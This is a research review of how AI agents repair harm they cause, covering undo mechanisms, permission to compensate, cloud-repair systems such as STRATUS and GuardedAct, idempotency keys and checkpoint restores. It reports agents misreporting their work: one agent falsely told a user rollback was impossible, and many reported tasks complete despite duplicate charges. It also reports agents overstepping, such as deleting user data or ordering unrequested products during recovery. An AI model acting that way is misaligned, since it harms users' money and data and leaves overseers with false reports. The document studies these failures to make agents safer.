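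The researchers then used the comparisons to improve an agent's repairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote ten recovery plans for each incident, and a second model chose one. In one version the second model was GPT-4.1, which followed a written list of what people value, and in the other it was a small model trained on the 1,130 comparisons.

The researchers tested both on BackBench, a set of 50 tasks on a Linux desktop in which an agent has already caused harm, such as exposing personal data or running malicious code. The agent had either 15 or 50 steps to repair the harm. People then watched videos of pairs of attempts and picked the better one in each pair, and the researchers converted these choices into Elo points, the scale used to rank chess players.

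| Comparison | Elo lead | Share of choices it would win |
|---|---|---|
| Trained chooser over the plain agent | 120 | 67% |
| Written list over the plain agent | 75 | 61% |
| Trained chooser over the written list | 45 | 56–57% |

Both choosers clearly beat the plain agent, especially with only 15 steps. One chooser's 45-point lead over the other is much less certain, because it was within the margin of error and an automated judge ranked the two in the opposite order.

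BackBench mainly tests the second decision, which repair to attempt. Li and colleagues assumed that something else had detected the harm, and they told the agent what had happened. They also gave it the computer's administrator password, so it rarely had to ask whether it was allowed to act. Their main score measures which attempt people preferred, not how often the repair removed the harm.

The study supports having a model draft several repairs and compare them before acting, but not running the chosen repair unchecked. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the same intervention can rescue some runs and disrupt others. It would be safer for the model to propose a plan and for fixed code to check each step against the tool's reversibility class and the agent's permissions, then send anything irreversible to a person. If the same repair keeps working, a developer can turn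 it into a declared pair so that the model no longer has to invent it.

### Does permission to act include permission to undo?

SagaLLM and RAC both start compensating automatically, without checking whether the agent is allowed to. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) also describes an automatic rollback. A central component decides whether an agent may act, and it starts the rollback if a system that has to enforce the decision, such as the network or the identity service, reports a failure. Undoing actions automatically has practical advantages. Someone who lets an agent book a room probably wants it to be able to cancel the booking, and the free cancellation deadline could pass while the agent waits for permission.

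Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, takes a stricter view. Agent libOS is a runtime that controls an agent's tool calls much as an operating system controls programs. It runs an operation only if all of these conditions hold:

- The agent's process is still active.
- The agent holds a *capability*, a specific permission to do this to this resource.
- The operation is within any limits set for the task.
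- A fixed policy or a person approves it.
- Enough of the budget remains.
- The call goes through an interface that the runtime controls.

One condition can't make up for another, so a person's approval doesn't help an agent that lacks the capability. Records don't grant permission. A log entry proving that the agent booked a room doesn't permit it to cancel the booking, and restoring an old checkpoint doesn't bring back a permission that someone has since withdrawn.

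Agent libOS doesn't compensate for anything itself, but Zhang specifies that any future compensation feature would have to be a new operation with its own permission and audit record. In 33 scripted tasks, Agent libOS allowed no unauthorised effects among 119, while a simple confirmation step allowed 20 among 64. This is evidence for checking permissions at the point of action, but not for how well separate permission for compensations would work. *Always-On Agents* found no study among 435 that scored the rollback of a tool's side effects after the agent's authority had lapsed.

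Zhang's rule seems safer, because a compensating action can have effects that the original permission didn't cover. A traveller who approves a $300 room has not obviously approved a $50 fee for cancelling it, or the risk that the hotel will then be full. A tool that cancels bookings may also be able to cancel ones the agent didn't make.

The traveller can avoid the delay by granting a narrow permission to undo at the start. Suppose the hotel's cancellation fee rises from $50 to $300 at 6 p.m. When the traveller approves the trip, the system could issue a permission to cancel this one booking, once, for up to $50, before 6 p.m. After that, the agent would have to ask. Agent libOS capabilities can already include conditions, an expiry time and a limit on uses. The system could also give this permission to the recovery code but not the model, so that the model couldn't mistakenly cancel the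 room on its own.

An agent may also lose its permission in the middle of a recovery. *Permission to Retry* (Marla and Bhatnagar, 2026) describes a refund that goes through although the confirmation is lost. Before the agent can resume, the person it acts for loses the right to issue refunds. The agent should not send the refund again, but somebody still needs to know whether it went through. The paper therefore separates permission to act from permission to check.

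They ran 42 scripted sequences of events on each of two workflow systems. A policy that only looked up the earlier request, and never sent it again, met their safety rules in all 42. A policy that sent the request again under its original approval met them in 30. The lookup-only policy could not determine six outcomes on each system, and in those cases it kept the money set aside until someone could find out what had happened. An agent that loses permission to make changes should therefore usually keep permission to read.

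Permission could also depend on how often an agent needs recovery. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) warns that reliable undo may make careless action acceptable, and proposes that each compensation should reduce trust in the agent that caused the failure. The penalty would need to depend on the cause. If an agent cancels the hotel because the rental company has run out of cars, it has done nothing wrong, and penalizing it would encourage it to leave bookings in place.

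### What a repair report should tell the user

RAC records a rollback in the agent's context so the agent doesn't carry on as if the cancelled work still existed. In Perera and colleagues' example, the agent can avoid charging the customer a change fee because its context shows that the hotel change failed. The user needs a separate account of how the repair affected their money, data and plans.

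*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing the consequences of an undo, not just the command. For example, "Deleted the message" leaves out that 40 people may have read it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that change their own memory and skills, adds that a claim of recovery should cover what was repaired and tested, what the recovery can't reach and what is still uncertain. For the trip, such a report could be short.

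| What to include | In the trip example |
|---|---|
| What went wrong | The rental company had no cars, and the flight and hotel were already booked. |
| What the agent undid | It cancelled both bookings. The airline and the hotel have confirmed this, with these reference numbers. |
| What remains changed | The hotel kept $50. |
| What is uncertain | The refunds of $400 and $250 have not yet reached the traveller's card. |
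| What the user can do | Ask the hotel to waive the fee, or tell the agent to look for another trip. |

Fixed code should fill in the report's amounts, reference numbers and confirmations from the log and the companies' replies. A model can write the surrounding sentences, but it should not supply the facts from memory. The Replit agent told its user that rollback was impossible when it wasn't. A report that took the available recovery options from the platform would have avoided this error.

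The agent's report matters even more if the harm can't be undone. Li and colleagues' guidance for judging BackBench attempts credits an agent that documents what was lost, explains the implications to the user, preserves the relevant logs and takes steps to prevent a repeat.

The agent's actions may also affect people other than the user. A colleague might have planned a dinner around the hotel booking, or a customer might find a wrong entry in their account. *When Agents Act Unwatched* proposes giving each action an identifier that these people can quote to challenge the action, without needing access to the agent or its original instructions. The organisation also has to keep the evidence long enough for them to notice the problem.

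## Does an undo mechanism make agents safer at repairing live systems?

An undo mechanism tripled the number of problems an agent solved in one set of cloud-repair experiments but made no difference in another. Neither set measured how much damage the agents did, so there is better evidence that undo makes repairs succeed than that it makes them safer.

Cloud operations are a useful test because the agent's whole task is repair. A large online service consists of many small programs that depend on each other, and monitoring software already measures their health. The agent usually doesn't cause the first fault, but if its repair fails, it has to correct its own error on a system that people are using.

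Measuring success is still harder in operations than in programming, where an agent can run tests. Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver (2026) point out in *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* that the nearest equivalents to tests in operations mostly reveal harm after it has happened.

### How STRATUS undoes a failed repair

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a repair system for Kubernetes, which is widely used software for running programs across many machines. STRATUS has four agents, and fixed code decides which one runs next:

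- The detection agent looks for failures.
- The diagnosis agent works out the cause.
- The mitigation agent plans a repair and carries it out.
- The undo agent reverses the repair if it fails.

The first two agents can only read. Before the mitigation agent changes anything, STRATUS saves the old state on a *stack*, a list whose newest item comes off first. STRATUS therefore undoes changes in reverse order, as a saga usually does.

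Kubernetes makes undoing changes fairly easy. An engineer describes the desired state, such as three running copies of a program, and Kubernetes keeps adjusting the system to match. STRATUS can therefore undo many changes by restoring the old description. The undo agent uses a language model only to keep calling a rollback tool until the stack is empty, and the tool determines what to restore.

STRATUS requires every action to have an undo, much as in a system of compensation pairs. It blocks some actions that have none and makes others recoverable, for example by moving a file to a backup volume when the agent asks to delete it.

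### The no-regression rule

Chen and colleagues call their safety rule *transactional no-regression*. It gives each state s of the system a severity score:

μ(s) = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

A is the number of active alerts, V the number of broken service guarantees and L the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive. If the whole system is down, the severity is infinite.

Suppose a repair takes the system from state s₀ to state s₁. STRATUS commits the repair only if the system is still running and

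μ(s₁) ≤ μ(s₀).

Otherwise, it restores s₀. If the severity was b when STRATUS detected the fault, it can't be above b after any completed attempt, because a committed repair doesn't raise it and an aborted one returns the system to where it started. This guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- Only one agent at a time can change the system.
- Undo restores the earlier state exactly.
- Each repair has a maximum number of commands, which Chen and colleagues set at 20.

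Suppose an online shop has two failing services, reviews and recommendations. Each failing service raises one alert with a weight of 1, and nothing else is wrong. The agent decides that the database address is out of date and changes it in five services. The old address was correct, so search, the shopping cart and checkout stop working too.

| Step | Failing services | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS detects the fault | 2 | 2 |
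| The agent changes the address in five services | 5 | 5 |
| STRATUS finds that 5 is more than 2 and aborts | 5 | 5 |
| The undo agent restores the five old addresses | 2 | 2 |

After the undo, the agent can try something else from the original state, but nobody could check out while the bad repair was in place. The rule limits severity only between repairs, when STRATUS's other agents look at the system, but customers are also affected during repairs. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, severity rises from 15 to 30 before the undo returns it to 15.

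The rule also allows a repair that leaves severity unchanged. If the agent fixed reviews but broke checkout, the score would stay at 2 and STRATUS would commit the repair. The formula weights kinds of problem but not particular services, so it scores a checkout failure the same as a reviews failure, even though checkout matters more.

### What happened without undo

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two benchmarks that inject faults into small cloud systems. Using GPT-4o, it solved 9 of 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab (69.2%) and 9 of 18 in ITBench (50%). The best other agents using GPT-4o solved 46.2% and 9.2%, respectively. On AIOpsLab, STRATUS took 812 seconds and cost $0.88 per problem, compared with 223 seconds and $0.21 for the runner-up, largely because it retried hard problems up to nine times.

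They then removed parts of the system:

| Version of STRATUS | AIOpsLab | ITBench |
|---|---|---|
| Undo and retry | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Retry without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| One attempt | 15.4% | 11.1% |

On AIOpsLab, retrying without undo solved one more problem than a single attempt, while adding undo solved six more. One recorded run shows why undo helped: a hotel-booking system's databases couldn't start because their storage definitions were missing. The agent created one definition but named the wrong storage provider, which Kubernetes doesn't let anyone change afterwards. STRATUS undid this by deleting the bad definition, and on the second attempt the agent created all six definitions correctly.

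The bad definition probably hadn't raised the severity score, so the formal rule would have let it stay. In practice, STRATUS undoes any attempt that fails to solve the problem, even if it did no measurable harm. The AIOpsLab result is therefore better evidence for clearing away failed attempts, as ACID-Agent does in data analysis, than for the no-regression rule.

The undo mechanism made no difference on ITBench because the agent could clear the alerts in eight of the 18 problems by restarting the failing programs. Restarting removed the injected faults, but many real faults would persist.

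The AIOpsLab gain is large, but it comes from 13 problems and the most favourable temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of a model's output. At four other temperatures, the full system solved between 33.3% and 56.4% of the problems. Chen and colleagues warn that agents without undo can leave a system worse than they found it, but they don't report how often that happened. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey, notes that the evidence for rollback and similar practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

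Stronger models may need undo less. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) ran several agents on 90 repair problems. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, STRATUS repaired 78.5% and Claude Code, whose rewind command covers only file edits, repaired 75.6%. When the researchers added brief, unrelated disturbances, STRATUS's rate fell to 61.1%, while Claude Code's was little changed at 76.3%. The researchers credit undo and retry for STRATUS's lead in the runs without disturbances, but they didn't test STRATUS with undo removed, and the two agents differ in many other ways.

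### Rehearsing a repair in a copy

STRATUS finds out whether a repair is harmful by trying it on the live system. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes GuardedAct, which tries each repair on a simulated copy first. A language model proposes repairs from a list of five types, such as restarting a service or returning to an old configuration. GuardedAct then simulates each one for 60 seconds, using simple stand-ins for the real services. The stand-ins replay the last five minutes of measurements.

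The simulation estimates the repair's *blast radius*, meaning how much of the system it would disrupt:

B(a) = Σ w(s) × p(s | a)

The sum covers every service s within three links of the one being repaired. The weight w(s) reflects how much traffic the service handles, and p(s | a) is the share of the simulated minute in which repair a would leave it much slower or produce many more errors. GuardedAct combines this with a score r(a) for how easily someone could reverse that type of repair:

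C(a) = 1 − (B(a) / Bₘₐₓ) × (1 − r(a))

Bₘₐₓ is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed for the same incident. If C(a), the confidence in rollback, is at least 0.6, GuardedAct runs the repair. Otherwise, it refers the decision to a person.

A restart is hard to reverse, so its r is only 0.10. If its blast radius is half the largest, its confidence is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, so a person decides. Returning to an old configuration has an r of 0.90, so its confidence cannot fall below 0.90. The gate will always allow it, even if the rehearsal predicts that it would disrupt every service. Proposing one repair with a much larger blast radius also raises Bₘₐₓ, which makes all the others look safer.

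Cai and colleagues ran 500 trials on a test social network, with five kinds of fault.

| Method | Recovered within 5 minutes | Healthy services harmed | Repairs sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's repair, run directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 0% |
| Fixed rules | 66.0% | 19.8% | 0% |
| Model limited to five repair types | 78.0% | 14.2% | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 35% |

Unlike the STRATUS experiments, this one measured harm, and the reduction was large. But more than half of the reduction came from limiting the model to five types of repair, before any rehearsal. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) similarly proposes limiting agents to seven basic recovery actions and having fixed code check each one before it runs. GuardedAct was also the only method that could send repairs to a person, and Cai and colleagues don't explain how they counted those cases.

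Two of their other results are hard to reconcile. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raised recovery to 94%, with only 5% of repairs sent to a person. Removing the gate cut recovery by 14 to 20 points, even though it should change little more than how that 5% is handled.

A rehearsal can also miss harms that the copy doesn't reproduce. GuardedAct's stand-ins can predict that a restart will slow down checkout, but they can't show that it would lose orders, because they hold no real ones. If the diagnosis is wrong about which service is at fault, a repair can look safe in the copy and still be pointless or harmful in the live system.

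### Making inaction a choice

Most repair systems ask which repair to try. In July 2026, Dai, Yan and colleagues, in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026), added three other options: call a person, wait for more evidence, or do nothing. Their system learns from past incidents to choose among all of these, with the goal

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ ε.

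At step t, the reward rₜ is 1 for resolving the incident, 0 for a partial fix or calling a person, and negative for a failed repair. The cost cₜ marks a *false remediation*, a repair that fails or makes things worse. The factor γ gives later steps less weight, E is the expected value, and ε is the limit the operator sets on false remediation.

Before running a repair, the system also checks how far the effects could spread, how hard the repair would be to reverse, and how uncertain the outcome is. Each risk has its own limit, and exceeding any one rules the repair out. The system therefore rejects a repair that is too hard to reverse, even if it is likely to succeed.

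In one test, a network fault cut off a payment service. The standard response was to restart the service, which could have corrupted payments in progress. The restart scored 0.59 for irreversibility against a limit of 0.55, so the system rejected it and let existing connections finish instead, which resolved the incident in 52 seconds.

On a test railway-booking system with 41 services, the agent with a risk check had a false remediation rate of 11.2%, compared with 18.3% for a fixed runbook and 21.4% for a language model acting without a risk check. The 11.2% rate is slightly above the researchers' 10% limit, so operators shouldn't treat the limit as a guarantee.

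Much of the improvement may come from acting less often. The runbook always acted, whereas the new system called a person in 36.5% of cases. If the 11.2% is a share of all decisions, the new system was wrong in at least 17.6% of the cases it handled itself, which is hardly better than the runbook. But it seems to choose well which cases to hand over. When the researchers tuned four alternatives to call a person about equally often, their false remediation rates were 13.8% to 14.8%, compared with 11.4% for the new system.

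The risk checks also helped when the diagnosis was wrong. When 30% of incidents were given random diagnoses, the rate rose to 15.1%, still below the runbook's rate with correct diagnoses.

The system also calls people less when they are busy, which is a more doubtful feature. At a staff workload of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, it called someone in only 2.8% of cases. This spares tired engineers, but repairs are no safer when nobody is free to check them. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) recommends a more cautious policy, under which agents act alone only when the impact is low and strong checks are available. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a system for computer networks that blocks repairs that could affect too much of the network and sends them to a person. It automatically reverses the repairs it does run if the network's health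 gets worse.

### Repairs that work after a wrong diagnosis

In SREGym, each agent had to submit a diagnosis before it finished its repair, and Clark and colleagues scored the two separately. A language model compared the diagnosis with the true cause using nine yes-or-no questions, and its judgments closely matched a human expert's. Code then checked whether the fault was gone and the system was healthy. The table shows the results without added disturbances.

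| Agent and model | Repair succeeded, right diagnosis | Repair succeeded, wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89% | 62% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 54% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 76% | 35% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 68% | 22% |

A correct diagnosis clearly helps, but agents often succeeded without one. Sometimes they recognised a symptom and applied a familiar remedy. At other times they saw that the failure persisted, revised their diagnosis and tried again. STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.82 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a right one. Such repeated attempts are a good argument for undo, since an agent that will try several wrong repairs needs to reverse each one.

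A symptom that disappears is weak evidence that the agent understood the problem. Chen and colleagues argue that the agent often doesn't need to understand it, because moving work off a faulty machine restores the service whatever is wrong with the machine. That makes sense while customers are waiting, but it risks everyone considering the incident closed with the machine still faulty.

SREGym includes failures in which slow requests time out and programs keep retrying them, so the system stays overloaded after the original trigger has passed. Agents sometimes restored the system by fixing the retry settings and restarting the services, but they almost never found the limit on computing resources that had made it vulnerable.

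When the symptoms disappear, it would be better to keep the repair but leave the incident open until the cause is confirmed. Broader checks also help. In one AIOpsLab problem, every program appeared to be running normally, but 115 of 117 test requests failed because a service was running the wrong program file. STRATUS caught this because it tests requests as well as checking alerts and program status.

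### What a health score misses

Suppose two services fail because their shared disk is full. The agent deletes the oldest customer orders to make space, and both services recover. Severity falls from 2 to 0, so the no-regression rule commits the repair, although the company has lost data much as in the incidents described earlier. STRATUS tries to block such deletions or make them recoverable, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that its rules may miss some destructive commands. They also note that data inside applications and effects on outside systems are hard to undo. Restoring a Kubernetes description can restart a database program, but it can't recreate the deleted orders.

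It would be safer to make data loss a veto than to add a fourth term for it, because enough cleared alerts could still outweigh that term. Before committing, the system could check that no records have disappeared unexpectedly and that the backups still exist. *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (Erman, Francini and Papadis, 2026) describes other failures that a health score could miss, such as a fallback mode that enforces security policies less strictly while the service appears healthy.

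The timing of the check also matters. In the hotel-booking run, the agent's second repair was correct, but several programs were still crashing when the agent last looked. They recovered during a five-minute wait. An immediate check would have led STRATUS to undo a good repair, but a longer wait leaves more time for something else to change.

Such changes can cause the rule to keep a harmful repair or reverse a good one. If both of the shop's original failures end by themselves while the agent's repair breaks checkout, severity falls from 2 to 1 and STRATUS keeps the harmful repair. If an unrelated outage hits three services during a good repair, STRATUS reverses the repair. STRATUS has a lock that stops two of its agents from making changes at once, but the lock doesn't stop engineers or other software, so an undo could also erase their changes, as with Planarian.

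Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) show in *SRE-Marathon* how common this confusion could be when a system is under heavy strain. They injected about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at a time. Depending on the application, between 39% and 76% of alerts could have come from more than one fault. They also ran the same faults with no agent, which gives a fairer comparison than the system's state before a repair. Seven of the 19 combinations of method and model left customers with worse service than doing nothing, and the worst caused 50.5% more disruption. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active.

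STRATUS wasn't among the methods tested, so we can't tell from these results whether undo would have prevented the harm. But they show that a system needs some way to estimate what would have happened without the repair. Where a service runs as many identical copies, the agent could repair a few and compare them with the rest, since an unrelated outage would usually affect both groups. This doesn't work for a shared database, where any change reaches everyone at once.

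Even with good measurements, each failed trial can disrupt customers before the undo finishes. Odmark and colleagues built a controller that, like STRATUS, saves the old state and reverses changes that harm the service. Their controller allows only two reversals per incident and then waits for a person, while STRATUS allows nine retries.

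## What goes wrong when an agent retries or resumes after a failure?

An agent that retries an action may perform it twice, because a missing reply doesn't prove that the action failed. An agent that resumes from a checkpoint can also repeat actions, because the checkpoint has no record of what the agent did after it was saved. Idempotency keys prevent most of these duplicates, but only if the server honours them and every attempt at an action carries the same key. Language models can't be relied on to keep the key the same, so other software should manage it.

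### A charge with no reply

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent renewing a subscription for $1,200. The payment company charges the card, but the connection drops before its reply arrives, so the agent sees a timeout. It would see the same timeout if the request had never reached the company, or if the request were still in progress and the charge went through later.

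| What happened to the first request | Total charged if the agent stops | Total charged if it retries | Total charged if it retries with a working key |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never arrived | $0, and the subscription lapses | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| It went through, but the reply got lost | $1,200 | $2,400 | $1,200 |
| It is still in progress | $1,200 | $2,400 | $1,200 |

Without a key, neither stopping nor retrying is right in all three cases. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) proposes a strict rule that a retry is justified only if a key guarantees it can't cause a second charge, or if the evidence proves that the first request has ended without charging the card and can't do so later. By this rule, an agent that retries on a guess has made a mistake even if the guess turns out to be right.

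A refund can compensate for a double charge, but only if someone notices the charge. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on simulated services for payments, email, support tickets and similar work. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. In 80% of them, it also listed no action as uncertain.

### Checking before retrying

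The obvious precaution is to check the payment company's records and retry only if the charge isn't there. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes a wrapper around each tool that does this automatically. The strongest models already do this check themselves. When a reply got lost after the action had gone through, the six frontier models in Li's study, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, created a duplicate in 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for two weaker models.

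The same six models did much worse when checking couldn't settle the question:

| Fault | Runs with a duplicate, frontier models |
|---|---|
| The action went through but the reply got lost | 0.5% |
| The action went through but the server reported an error | 8% |
| The request was still in progress when the agent checked | 56% |
| The network delivered one request twice | 74% |

In the third case, the agent finds no charge, retries, and then the first request goes through as well. In the fourth, the agent receives an ordinary success message, so it has no reason to check anything.

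Li proves that checking cannot solve the third case unless the agent knows how long a request can stay in progress. Suppose an agent always finishes the renewal within T minutes if the first request never arrives, which means it has to retry within those T minutes. Suppose also that the first request did arrive but is slow, and that new charges take λ minutes to show up in the company's records. If the first charge goes through more than T + λ minutes after the timeout, every check the agent makes before retrying gives the same result as if the request had never arrived, so the agent retries and the customer pays $2,400. With T = 10 and λ = 2, any charge that goes through more than 12 minutes after the timeout becomes a double charge.

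Waiting longer makes this less likely but slows the work down. When Li let requests take anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours, a rule that waited an hour before checking got 84% of runs right, and the average run took 50 minutes. When keys were available for every action and software attached them automatically, 94% of runs were right and the average run took 1.5 minutes.

Incomplete records can lead to more duplicate actions than having no records. In runs where a fault left an action's outcome unclear, the frontier models created duplicates about 30% of the time when they could look up whether the action had happened, compared with 13% when they couldn't. Without a way to check, they usually asked a person. A tool's description should therefore include a warning if a recent action might not appear in the records yet.

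### How an idempotency key works

With an idempotency key, the agent doesn't have to work out what happened to the first request:

1. Before the first attempt, the agent or its runtime creates a unique key for the renewal and sends it with the request.
2. The server charges the card and saves the key together with the result. It should do both in one transaction, since a crash between the two could leave a charge with no key on record.
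3. If no reply arrives, the agent sends the same request with the same key.
4. The server finds the key and returns the saved result without charging the card again.

If the first request is merely slow, the server acts on whichever copy it processes first and ignores the other.

A server that doesn't support keys will ignore the key and charge the card twice. Even on a server that does, the first request must include the key, or the server will have nothing to match the retry with. The retry must also repeat the original details. Li's simulated payment service, which follows the rules of the payment processor Stripe, rejects a key that arrives with a different amount. Servers also discard keys eventually. *RetryBench* assumes that the server keeps them for 24 hours, after which the key alone no longer makes a retry safe.

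When Li made every service accept idempotency keys and changed nothing else, duplicates fell from 28% of runs to 4%. Agents attached the keys in 98% of runs. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a slow request led to a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from retries whose first attempt had no key, and from two cases where the agent made up a new key, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one.

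A safeguard can prevent a second charge without showing whether the first one happened. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, replayed recorded agent actions against a simulated service and crashed the runtime at chosen points. With every safeguard on, none of 200 crashed or repeated actions took effect twice, compared with 117 of 200 in simpler versions. When Xu stopped the runtime from checking the service's records after a crash, there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 cases where the crash came just after the action, the runtime could not determine whether the action had happened.

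The version with all the safeguards ran about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version, which could matter for a service that handles thousands of agents.

### UndoBench

An agent may fail to recover from a fault simply because it couldn't have done the task anyway. Sah and colleagues separate the two by running each task twice from the same starting point, once normally and once with a fault. They then count recoveries only among the pairs in which the normal run succeeded:

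recovery rate = (pairs in which both runs succeeded) / (pairs in which the normal run succeeded)

In the main study, the fault was always a lost acknowledgment. The agents attempted 12 business tasks, such as renewing a subscription or moving a database to a new format, in 2,880 pairs of runs, one normal and one with the fault. They succeeded in 2,406 of the normal runs (83.5%). In 1,124 of those 2,406 pairs (46.7%), they also recovered from the fault. A recovery that left a duplicate didn't count.

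The main study used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, which are much less capable than current ones. Sah and colleagues later repeated it with two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, which succeeded in 79.2% of normal runs.

| Method | Recovery rate, Llama models | Runs with duplicates, Llama models | Recovery rate, commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry after any error | 42.8% | 53.3% | 21.5% |
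| Retry with keys | 53.5% | 45.4% | 33.2% |
| Retry with keys that every service honours | Not tested | Not tested | 97.2% |

Keys seem to help only a little in the second row because just three of the 12 tasks used a service that honoured them. On those three, the Llama agents always recovered and never left a duplicate. Three other tasks were safe for different reasons, such as a database that rejected repeated changes. The remaining six had no protection, and on five of them every retry with a key caused a duplicate. When every service honoured keys, duplicates disappeared and most of the remaining failures were invalid replies from the models.

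The low recovery rates in the first two rows reflect the retry policy more than the models. The method in the first row resends a call after any error, while Li's agents could check the records before resending it. Li also tested software that retries failed calls without telling the model, as many programming libraries do. These automatic retries cut the share of runs with no missing or repeated action from 72% to 50%. Developers should turn them off for any action that isn't idempotent.

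Recovery also depends on when the fault strikes. When it struck before anything had changed, the commercial models recovered in 78.4% of pairs by simply retrying, with no duplicates among the tasks they could normally do. Sah and colleagues also tested four tasks in which the fault struck partway through a change with several parts, such as copying a large file in pieces. Simple retries and ordinary keys failed every time. A key can identify a repeated call, but it can't finish or clean up a partial change. Checking first raised the recovery rate to 25.9%, entirely because of one task in which the agent could see which part was already done.

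### Who should keep the key?

A model that writes its own requests may not reuse the same key when it retries. Liu and colleagues told models that a call had timed out, gave them the original key, and explained that reusing it was safe. The prompt also mentioned a second, invalid key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the right key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid one an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time. A payment shouldn't depend on the prompt being free of misleading labels, even if they are rare in practice.

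The problem is harder when agents write code. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied failures that arose naturally in recorded runs of AppWorld, the simulated set of personal apps. In a typical case, an agent writes a block of code that adds an item to a cart, saves an address and places an order. The third call fails after the first two have taken effect, and the agent rewrites the whole block and runs it again.

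Trofimov and Novikov found that about 25% of such recoveries caused harm that remained at the end of the run. Of the 30 harmful recoveries they confirmed, 20 repeated an action, 4 deleted things that belonged to the user, and 6 took a new, wrong action, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for. Most of the runs came from older models, so the rate may be lower now. Even perfect idempotency keys would not have prevented the last six, because those actions weren't repeats.

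Trofimov and Novikov also tried having a small model, gpt-oss-20b, label each action with a key. In 17 test cases this didn't measurably reduce harm, because the model gave repeated actions new keys. Software could instead calculate the key from the content of the call, so that identical calls get the same key. They estimate that this would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 cases. But it would also have matched legitimate actions in 30 runs, for example when an agent emptied a cart and then needed to add the same product again.

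Content-based keys work better when an ordinary program retries the request. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026) reports that on 1 May 2026, a server returned an error to a program whose request had already started an agent. Eight seconds later, the program sent an identical request. The developers fixed this by having the service store each request for 30 seconds and return the original reply to any identical request in that time. Because the window is short, the service is unlikely to treat a genuine second request as a repeat.

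For agents, the runtime should create one key for each intended action, save it outside the conversation, and replace any key the model supplies on a retry with the saved one. Li recommends much the same. The runtime still has to decide whether a new call is a retry or a separate action. It could reduce guessing by holding any similar call until the earlier one is resolved. If the traveller wants two identical hotel rooms, the agent can book the second once the first is confirmed.

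### Resuming from a checkpoint

Restoring a checkpoint can make an agent repeat an action even when it received the reply to the original one. *Safe to Resume?*, by Wu and colleagues, describes how this happens in LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents that saves a checkpoint after each stage of a task. When someone restores a checkpoint, LangGraph reruns everything after that point, including calls to the model and to outside tools. CrewAI, another framework, skips tasks that its checkpoint lists as complete, but it reruns any that finished after the checkpoint was saved.

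The restored agent may also lose track of something it created. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, an agent asks a cloud service for a new access credential and crashes before recording it. After the restore, the agent asks again and receives a second credential. It manages only the second, and the first stays active without anyone knowing it exists.

Conventional software can guard against repeated actions by saving any random values it uses. After being restored to an earlier state, it can then send exactly the same request again and rely on the server to recognise the repeat. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that a language model writes the request afresh and may word it differently. This can happen even at a temperature of 0, where a model should always pick its most likely next token, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change which token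 is most likely.

In one example, an agent creates a random reference number and transfers $500 to Bob. The agent then crashes, and its framework restores a checkpoint from before the transfer. When the agent retries the transfer, it creates a different reference number, so the bank treats the retry as a new payment and Bob receives $1,000. Both payments look normal in the bank's records.

Zheng and colleagues reproduced this using Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. All 10 runs that restored a checkpoint made the transfer twice, and none of the 10 runs without a restore did. The checkpoint came just before the transfer, so the restored agent had no record of the payment and made it again. The comparison shows that the restore caused the duplicates, but not how common they are in practice.

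A survey of 12 agent frameworks found reports of repeated or leftover effects in all of them, such as CrewAI resending emails and the automation tool n8n repeating charges. None of the 12 guaranteed that an action would take effect exactly once. Some of the reported problems had causes other than checkpoints, so the reports are stronger evidence that duplicates are widespread than that restores cause them. Restoring a checkpoint can also let an agent use the same approval twice, unless the service that accepts approvals keeps its own record of them.

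The remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose, also called ACRFence, would keep a log of irreversible actions that a restore doesn't erase. When the restored agent makes a call, a second language model would compare it with the log:

- If the call has the same purpose as a logged one, such as another $500 transfer to Bob, ACRFence would return the saved reply without paying again.
- If the purpose has changed, for example because the money would go to Carol, ACRFence would block the call until someone explicitly started a new branch of the task.

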